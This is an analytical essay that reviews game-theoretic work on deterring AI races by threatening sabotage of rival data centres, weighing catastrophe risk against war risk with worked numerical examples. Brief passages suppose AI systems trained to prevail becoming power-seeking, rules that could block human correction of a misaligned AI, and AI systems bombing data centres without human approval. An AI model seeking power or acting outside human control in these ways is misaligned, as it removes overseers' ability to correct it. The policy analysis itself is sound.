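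In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) studies a state that uses low-level conflict to slow a rising rival instead of fighting a full preventive war. In the earlier example, suppose limited sabotage lowers the declining state's payoff by 3 and keeps its chance of winning a war next year at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The rising state could then get only 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44 by fighting next year. Peace would give the declining state up to 100 − 44 − 3 = 53, more than the 50 it would get from war now.

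Schram's idea is probably the best theoretical argument for MAIM's lower steps, since it shows how sabotage could prevent a war instead of starting one. But the sabotage must slow the victim substantially, and the victim must tolerate it, both of which are doubtful for AI. If the victim repairs the damage within weeks, the saboteur must again choose between war and decline.

### What would push a government to attack over AI

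In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive attack over AGI and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, the downsides of those measures, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

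A government that expects a war anyway compares fighting now with fighting later, and the cost of war doesn't affect its choice because it is the same in both cases. In the example, fighting now is worth 60 − c to the declining state and fighting next year is worth 28 − c, where c is the cost of war, so the state prefers to fight now however large c is.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to start a war over it, but few people would want to keep them ignorant. The pressure to attack is weaker if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the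 military, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up.

They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, a conclusion they keep in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This finding fits MAIM less well. Under MAIM, the state that is behind threatens the leader's unfinished project, but the more likely attacker is a leader that already has AGI and sees a rival about to get it. That leader would know what AGI is worth, and AGI might make the attack easier. The rival couldn't deter the leader by threatening the leader's project, because that project is already finished.

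Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three dangers in an AI race, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not work. It is also hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. The science-fiction argument is weaker now that a former American official is urging agencies to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues also note that the same complacency leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control.

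Their main counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a state would be especially likely to accept such a risk if its rival's AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also cause a war indirectly. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the race raises the stakes in any crisis there. Delaney adds that if a war over Taiwan had already begun, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

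Specialists disagree about when the danger is greatest. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether it lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If the ambiguous period is worse, getting through it quickly might help, and one contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that accelerating AGI development could improve stability. But in Burdette and Demelash's framework, rapid change is one of the factors that make a preventive attack more tempting.

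### The fear of a first strike

A government may attack because it expects its rival to attack within days or hours. Powell finds that the basic mechanism is the same as in preventive war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain that if a state in this position doesn't strike first, the advantage passes to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift of power.

Fear of being attacked can itself make an attack more likely. Suppose two governments face each other in a crisis, and neither knows how nervous the other is. Suppose also that 10 per cent of governments would attack whatever they believed, another 15 per cent would attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 8 per cent, a further 20 per cent if it was above 20 per cent, and a further 25 per cent if it was above 40 per cent. The 10 per cent who would always attack are enough to make the most nervous group attack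 too, which raises the chance of an attack to 25 per cent. That leads the next group to attack and raises the chance to 45 per cent, which leads the third group to attack and raises it to 70 per cent, although only 10 per cent of governments would have attacked without this fear.

Laboratory games can separate fear from greed as motives for attack. In *Preemptive Strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), two players each held some money, and a player could pay a small amount to destroy a larger amount of the other's. An attack also took away the victim's ability to attack. Attacking earned no money, and both players did best if neither attacked. Players attacked more often when both could attack than when only one could, which suggests fear rather than spite. *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) uses a similar game, in which a player can cripple an opponent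 but gains nothing material from it.

In such games, very little distrust is enough to give a player reason to attack. If attacking costs 5 and being attacked costs 60, a player who cares only about money should attack once the chance that the other is about to attack exceeds roughly 8 per cent.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in AI rivalries. Players risk small sums against strangers they cannot talk to, and an attack always disarms the victim. Sabotaging an AI project leaves the victim's missiles and cyber units intact, so striking first gives little protection against retaliation.

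A state may still feel it has to act quickly. Hackers' access to a rival's network lasts only until the rival finds the flaw they used, so a government that expects a crisis may want to use its access before losing it. The pressure to act would be much stronger if AI threatened nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable every weapon would probably leave some, potentially dozens of warheads, ready for retaliation.

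Hidden sabotage also creates the information problem that Fearon described. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. The attacker can't easily correct this mistake, because revealing its access would let the victim remove it.

### Misread sabotage and retaliation

Large computer systems often fail without anyone attacking them. Suppose a training run has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given month, and its owner puts the chance that a rival will sabotage it at 1 per cent. If the run fails, the chance that there was sabotage is about 9 per cent. In a crisis, the owner might put the initial chance of sabotage at 10 per cent, and the same failure would then mean a 53 per cent chance that there was sabotage. Ordinary spying can cause similar confusion,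 since a victim who finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder was copying files or preparing to corrupt them.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. If the United States assumed China was responsible and retaliated, China would see an unprovoked attack and might respond. An attacker could make this mistake more likely by hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid.

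Even when the victim identifies the attacker correctly, the two sides may disagree about how serious the attack was. Delaney thinks that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended, because this infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. The victim might then respond in a way that it considers proportionate but the attacker considers excessive. If each response has a 30 per cent chance of provoking a more severe one, about 3 per cent of incidents will escalate three more times, compared with about 22 per cent if the chance is 60 per cent.

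Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes the steps of the escalation ladder, as well as assassinating leading AI researchers and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics across the United States. He considers the most severe actions much less likely than cyberattacks.

### Whether the threat makes a leader rush or hide

A leader that expects an attack might finish its AI sooner instead of stopping. A state in Tan's model already has a reason to rush, because in the earlier example deploying was worth −20 and letting the rival deploy was worth −100. But Tan's states can only deploy or wait, so the model doesn't include sabotage.

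Suppose only one of the states can attack, and its attack stops the other's project for good with probability a. Waiting is now worth −100(1 − a) to that state, so it prefers to wait and attack if a is above 80 per cent. The shared loss no longer cancels out, because the state that waits may be able to prevent it. If a disaster cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race merely by making states more afraid of a larger one. But if a state can disable its rival's project, the limited disaster could persuade it to attack.

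When both can attack whichever one tries to deploy, a disaster is again equally likely whichever state goes ahead, and the shared loss cancels out. What remains is an expected prize of 90, against a deployment cost of 10. Deploying is better than waiting as long as

90(1 − a) > 10

so the threat deters only if attacks work more than 89 per cent of the time. If an attack also did 20 units of damage, 67 per cent would be enough.

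The threat can also affect how much care the leader takes. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − exp(−λτ)

To see what an attack might change, suppose that λ is 0.1 a month and that the prize V and the disaster D are both worth 100. While the leader works on safety, it loses its project at a monthly rate s, which leaves it with nothing. It does best to deploy when the remaining risk has fallen to

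s/(s + λ) × V/(V + D)

The table assumes that s is 2 per cent even without a threat of sabotage, for instance because a rival might finish first. It leaves out the danger from the rival's own project.

| Monthly rate of losing the project | Months of safety research | Risk at deployment | Chance of reaching deployment | Overall risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (no threat) | 25 | 8% | 61% | 5.1% |
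| 5% | 18 | 17% | 41% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 14 | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 11 | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9 | 42% | 1% | 0.5% |

A weak threat of sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely, because the leader cuts safety research and still has a good chance of deploying. A strong threat makes the leader even more careless but usually stops it from deploying. Covert sabotage that works only occasionally could therefore be worse than none. The rival could avoid this problem by sparing a leader that is visibly doing safety work, if it can tell that work from work that makes the system more capable.

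A leader that successfully hides its project has less reason to hurry, but its rivals have more reason to attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Tan argues that a leader can put safety first if it knows from monitoring that its rival is far behind. Near the end of the race, however, a state that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. If it could sabotage the leader instead, it might not need to deploy the system, but it would risk a war.

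### Threats too dangerous to believe

The more damage a war would do, the less a builder believes that its rival would risk one. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might wrongly conclude that China is bluffing. A government convinced that its rival's AI will leave it helpless can make a credible threat, but the same conviction makes preventive war likely.

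Thomas Schelling proposed a way around this problem during the Cold War. A state that would never start a war deliberately can still take a step that might lead to one by accident. Suppose the rival would lose 280 if the project succeeded, the builder would gain 60 by continuing, and each would lose 2,000 in a war. If a step is sure to stop the project, the rival should be willing to take it at any risk of war up to 14 per cent. The builder should hold back if the risk is above 3 per cent. The rival can therefore credibly threaten any step with a risk between those figures, and the threat should deter the builder. But if the builder expects to gain 300 by continuing, only a risk above 15 per cent would deter it, which is more than the rival will accept.

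Supporters of MAIM can reply that covert and limited steps, which Delaney expects China to take first, keep the conflict contained. Some evidence supports this. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how governments have kept quiet about a rival's covert operations to limit the pressure to escalate. For example, American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War but did not say so publicly. Kreps and Schneider (2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for other attacks with comparable effects.

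This is reasonable evidence that a single covert operation is unlikely to start a war. But MAIM may require many operations, because each causes only a temporary delay. If each has a 2 per cent chance of escalating, as in the earlier table of attacks, one operation a month gives a 22 per cent chance of escalation within a year and 52 per cent within three years. A government that can ignore a few ruined training runs would still find it hard to ignore the loss of its leading AI project.

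An alternative is to make attacks less attractive by making data centres more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller recommend this, as do Burdette and Demelash, according to Clark. Doing so would reduce the risk of a preventive attack by giving up the deterrent MAIM relies on.

### Reassuring a fearful rival

The builder could instead try to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might demonstrate restraint, by which they mean showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival even if it could.

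A rival may not need complete reassurance to refrain from attacking. It might doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy its adversaries. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold. It then sees a 12.5 per cent chance of an existential threat. If that threat would do it 1,000 units of harm, and an attack certain to prevent it would do it 80, the rival attacks, because its expected loss from holding back is 125. If reassurance reduces the chance of hostile use from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 50, and the rival doesn't attack. The reassurance also needs to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

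Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to any promise. Incentives that restrain the United States today may mean little once it is dominant, and a future government may want different things from the present one. They use these obstacles to judge several kinds of costly signal:

- A cost that the United States pays whatever it does later proves little, because an aggressive government would also pay it to avoid an attack until it became dominant.
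- A public promise makes aggression costly to the country's reputation. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may no longer care what other states think.
- A deposit that the United States forfeits if it breaks its word gives it a material reason to keep it. If an aggressive government valued dominance at 500, a deposit of 600 would restrain it, as long as the government could not use its dominance to take the money back.

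More ambitiously, the United States could build AI that is unable or unwilling to help it attack other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write this restriction into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But users can often get around such rules, and hardware that limits what an AI can do may take several years to develop. The rival would also have to confirm that the United States had no other system in a secret data centre. Even a harmless-looking AI could speed up research that leads to new weapons.

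The rule would also have to carry over when one AI system helps to build the next. Delaney suggests requiring each system to block any attempt to create a successor that lacks the rule. Patell and Guest warn that this would probably suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which they need in order to prevent accidents. A guarantee against American domination could therefore make it harder to correct a misaligned AI. The rule also wouldn't address the other reason to attack, which is the fear that American engineers will lose control of their AI. A rival may have that fear even if it trusts American intentions completely.

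Tan proposes that the winner share the benefits of AI. With the earlier numbers in his model, the leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both states together only if the state that came second received about 48 per cent of the benefits. That is a large share for a winner to give up, and Powell's problem applies here too, because a state with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share and keep everything. Handing over some of the technology before the shift in power would be more convincing than promising to pay money afterwards, but it would give the rival dangerous AI.

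## Whether the threat lowers the total risk

The same threat of sabotage might prevent an AI catastrophe or start a war, so both effects have to go into one sum. Let c be the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody makes the threat, and c′ the lower chance if the race slows down. The threat slows the race with probability δ. If it fails, the builder's haste or secrecy adds a to the chance of a catastrophe. The threat also adds ω to the chance of a major war, and λ is how bad that war would be relative to the catastrophe, so λ = 1 means equally bad. With the threat, the total risk is

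δc′ + (1 − δ)(c + a) + λω

Without it, the total is c. The threat therefore lowers the total risk if

δ(c − c′) > (1 − δ)a + λω

Nobody has measured these inputs, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the threat works 30 per cent of the time and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent when it does. The left side is then 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points. If a failed threat does no harm (a = 0), the threat lowers the total risk as long as the weighted war risk is below 4.5 points, which is equivalent to a 9 per cent chance of a war half as bad as the catastrophe. If a failed threat adds 5 points to the risk of catastrophe, this offsets 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of the benefit, and the weighted war risk must be below 1 point.

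In the table's central case, a and ω are both 2 points, λ is 0.5, and the threat lowers the total risk by 2.1 points. Each row changes one input and gives the new reduction in points. A negative number means the threat raises the total risk.

| Input | Central value | Unfavourable value | Favourable value | Break-even value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the threat works, δ | 30% | 10%: −1.3 | 60%: 7.2 | 18% |
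| Catastrophe risk without restraint, c | 20% | 10%: −0.9 | 40%: 8.1 | 13% |
| Catastrophe risk with restraint, c′ | 5% | 15%: −0.9 | 1%: 3.3 | 12% |
| Extra risk if the threat fails, a | 2 points | 8 points: −2.1 | 0: 3.5 | 5 points |
| Added chance of war, ω | 2 points | 10 points: −1.9 | 0: 3.1 | 6.2 points |
| Weight of a war, λ | 0.5 | 2: −0.9 | 0.1: 2.9 | 1.55 |

Over these ranges, c and δ make the most difference. The threat can't change c, so a government designing one should care most about δ, the chance that the threat works. Point for point, however, a adds the most risk. Each extra point of a raises the total risk by 0.7 points, whereas an extra point of δ lowers it by only 0.17. δ makes so much difference because informed people disagree about it by tens of points.

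The inputs also depend on each other. Suppose a rival whose threat has failed goes on to attack half of the time, and a physical attack leads to a major war 30 per cent of the time. If the builder believes the threat and δ is 60 per cent, ω is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 points, and the total risk falls by about 5 points. If the builder doubts the threat and δ is only 30 per cent, ω is 10.5 points and the total risk rises by about 2 points. These figures ignore any good that the attack itself might do. A severe threat can therefore be anything from the best option to one of the worst, depending on whether the builder believes it.

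### Which inputs people dispute

Hendrycks and Khoja think a well-designed threat would restrain a builder, while Mazarr thinks the builder wouldn't believe it. Delaney's estimate of 25 per cent falls between these views. With δ at that value and the other inputs unchanged, the threat lowers the total risk by about 1.3 points. But the six-month delay in his estimate might reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 20 to 15 per cent, in which case the threat raises the total by the same amount. Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down. If one in five of those confrontations became a major war, ω would be 3.4 points.

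*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, focuses mainly on how long the restraint lasts. They expect deterrence to slow AI without stopping it, because algorithms and chips will keep improving until dangerous AI no longer needs a huge data centre. The value of c′ then depends on what people do with the extra time. They could use it to make AI safer and to prepare institutions for it. But states that police each other might also train their AI systems to prevail over a powerful adversary, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which effect is larger, and point out that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

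They also can't determine whether an open race or a threat of sabotage raises the risk of nuclear escalation more, since both raise it. ω is therefore the difference between two risks of war, and it could be negative. Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the danger comes from the race implies that ω is small. Barnett and Scher's ratings also suggest a small ω, since mutual threats and an American project to win the race get the same high rating for risk of war.

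Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack over AI is unlikely. That is good for ω but bad for δ, because a builder has little reason to stop if an attack is unlikely. For the same reason, a defense of MAIM is inconsistent if it assumes that states will almost certainly attack when arguing that the threat works, but that they almost certainly won't when arguing that it is safe.

People who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe don't need to settle any of this. If c is 2 per cent, a threat that works 30 per cent of the time can lower it by at most 0.6 percentage points. They might still want to prevent a rival from dominating them, but domination is a different kind of loss. A government may count its rival's dominance as a catastrophe and its own as a success, so the same threat can lower the total risk by Beijing's count and raise it by Washington's.

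### An open race, a threat or an agreement

A threat could be better than an open race but worse than another option. The next table extends the central case by assuming that an open race carries a 4 per cent chance of a major war and that a limit both states keep would halve that chance.

| Policy | AI catastrophe | Major war | Total risk in points (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open race | 20% | 4% | 22.0 |
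| Open race with well-protected projects | 20% | 2% | 21.0 |
| Threat of sabotage | 16.9% | 6% | 19.9 |
| Seeking an agreed limit, with a 10% chance of success | 18.5% | 3.8% | 20.4 |
| Agreed limit that holds | 5% | 2% | 6.0 |

Mazarr proposes the protected projects in the second row. Protection makes war less likely but doesn't directly make the AI safer. It may help indirectly, since a leader that doesn't fear sabotage has less reason to cut its safety research short.

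An agreement that holds is far better than anything else in the table, so with these numbers, seeking one does more good than the threat if the chance of success is above 13 per cent. A government could pursue both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that they might complement each other, because deterrence would provide more time and cooperation would make better use of it. They firmly recommend cooperation but are unsure about deterrence, partly because the hostility it creates could ruin the talks. If the threat reduced the chance of an agreement from 20 to 10 per cent, that alone would raise the total risk by 1.6 points, cancelling most of the threat's benefit in the central case.

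*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the kind of limit MIRI has in mind. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's useful AI. This limit resembles the early red line in MIRI's amended version of MAIM. Under the amended MAIM, however, a state that disagrees with the line never agreed to be bound by it, so an attack looks like aggression. Under a treaty, the state has accepted the line and let inspectors in, so an attack is more likely to follow a real breach, and other countries are more likely to see it as enforcement.

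### Destroying data centres to enforce a deal

The most detailed plan for enforcing an agreement by sabotage is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries keep building data centres during the agreement, so if it collapses, they could race with far more computing power than before.

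Plan A deals with this by making the new computing power easy to destroy. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that each side would be able either to switch off the other's new chips or to destroy its new data centres. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that an attack would kill nobody and would be less likely to start a war. The destruction is meant to return both countries to the computing power they had before the deal, but it would not prevent a new race.

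Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a friendly criticism, shows most clearly how much depends on this part of the plan. Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A collapsed deal could therefore be more dangerous than no deal if nobody destroyed the new data centres.

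This can reverse the conclusion about whether to seek an agreement. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, as in the table, but half of the successful deals later collapse and a collapse doubles the risk of catastrophe to 40 per cent, the total risk is 22.2 points, slightly worse than an open race. Forethought adds that this extra risk matters less to people who are very pessimistic about the default course, since a catastrophe that is almost certain can't become much more likely. Kokotajlo is one of these pessimists. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, and he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. The project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. By these estimates, the possibility of the plan lowers the total risk by about 2 to 7 points, or more.

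Forethought doubts that a state could detect cheating and destroy the cheater's data centres within days, but worries most about whether it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks under mutual assured destruction would here stop a state from enforcing the deal, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy.

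Under the earlier condition for carrying out an attack, placing the data centres in a third country lowers the risk of war, but retaliation can still deter the attacker. Suppose an attack on such a site has an 80 per cent chance of averting a loss of 280, costs 20 to carry out, and carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would cost 2,000. The attacker gains 164 on average. If retaliation also destroys computing power worth 200 to the attacker, attacking would leave it 36 worse off, so it won't attack.

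China would have an extra reason to hesitate before enforcing the agreement, because doing so would weaken its position in the next race. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. If they destroyed everything built since the deal, the United States would have 80 per cent of what remained and China would have 8 per cent.

Forethought suggests two remedies. States could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone had checked it. States could instead restrict the growth of computing power first and let software improve slowly. If this turned out to be the more dangerous route, they could still build data centres later, whereas persuading them to demolish existing ones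 would be very difficult. This second remedy seems better because the agreement would depend less on an attack that governments would be reluctant to carry out. Its main drawback is that increasing capability through more computing power is probably safer than doing so through better software, partly because very large models can reason in text that people can read. Better software can also leak to secret projects more easily than new data centres can.

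### How quickly a cheat could break out

A state that discovers a breach could also respond by resuming its own AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines how much time it would have. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both pause. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

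This window shrinks during the pause even though neither side's AI improves and the capability gap stays the same. Chips keep accumulating, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. After a year of compliance it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months.

Gan then works out when both countries would agree to a pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. If the victim discovers a breach in time, it resumes development, and the cheat ends up with 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is at least 32 per cent, because

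0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Deterrence can therefore work with fairly poor monitoring. But if a government cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds, it succeeds about two times out of three.

The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring must be to find a breach in time. The intensity must be at least 0.383/w discoveries a month, where w is the window in months. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, the window must therefore be at least 6.9 months. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, whereas the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

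| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

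The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't show how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more convincing, and it agrees with Forethought's worry about accumulating chips. If a cheater needed only two weeks, the required monitoring would be about 15 times what either country in Gan's example would pay for. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In his example, a leader that waits until the pause ends at month 36 still reaches the most advanced AI first, so a government that cares only about finishing first could tolerate the breach.

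The game does not include sabotage, but suppose the victim could respond to a breach with an attack that cuts the cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0. A 22 per cent chance of discovery is then enough, the window can be as short as 4.4 months, and the agreement lasts about 31 months instead of 19. But the victim can get 1.0 by resuming development, so it will attack only if it expects to do better than that after allowing for the risk of war.

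Sabotage has a clearer advantage when racing is extremely dangerous. In Gan's underlying scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start. At that risk, the victim of a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to resume isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the cheat. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A state that wouldn't resume such a dangerous race might still be willing to disable the cheat's data centre.

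### Restraint without attacks

By September 2026, several heads of American AI companies supported slowing development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study when self-interested firms would do this without being forced to. They suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, two firms can avoid the danger entirely by advancing no faster than safety does.

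Each firm can sustain this pace by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. When the danger is moderate, the threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. It deters as long as each firm values steady progress more than a permanent race. The threat requires no attack and carries no direct risk of war. However, firms that expect each other to race will still race.

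Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the danger is also constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and a race would cause a disaster at a rate of 0.7 per unit of time, restraint can last only if the rival discovers hidden progress within about 14 per cent of the average time to disaster. At a rate of 0.9, discovery can take up to 55 per cent of that time, and at 1 or above it can take any length of time.

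In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger makes restraint easier, while in Gan's scenario it can make the threat behind an agreement collapse. The results differ mainly because a cheat can win more in Gan's game. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn more as they pull ahead, but a lead never gives them everything. In Gan's game, a successful breakout wins the whole strategic prize, and the victim loses its share. Whether states can rely on the threat to resume racing therefore depends partly on whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage.

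Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a hopeful conclusion partly by doubting that a lone racer's lead would be decisive. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each state 3, a mutual race gives each 2, and a lone racer gets 4 while its restrained rival gets 0. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 to reflect their doubt about its lead. A state still does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. They then raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. With that change, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the example shows how much their case depends on the benefits of cooperation.

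The May 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to accept a moratorium out of self-interest. It assumes that a state can either pause or race, and that if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing improves the odds of winning against a rival that pauses. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. If two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and are fairly certain that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give three outcomes:

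- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Human extinction would presumably put C far above 8.9, so a government that took a 15 per cent chance of it seriously would stop without being threatened. But governments act on the harm they perceive. Roussel and his co-authors argue that perceptions are moving in the right direction, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence that a government would give up a technology it thinks could decide its rivalry with another power.

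The threat of sabotage could persuade states to pause even if they fear a catastrophe too little to do so otherwise. The model has no attacks, but suppose a state that races alone faces an attack that would leave it with nothing. If the attack works more than 28 per cent of the time, pausing is better than racing alone even for a state that is indifferent to a catastrophe (C = 0). Mutual restraint can then hold for any C. Protecting an existing moratorium might therefore require a much less reliable attack than stopping a race already under way, provided both states trust each other to attack only after a breach.

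When one state is well ahead, it may need to deter the laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and C is 2.5. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard prefers to race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If the leader could stop the laggard's project just over a third of the time, the laggard would do better to pause too. The leader has less to fear from retaliation against its own project because it has already paused it.
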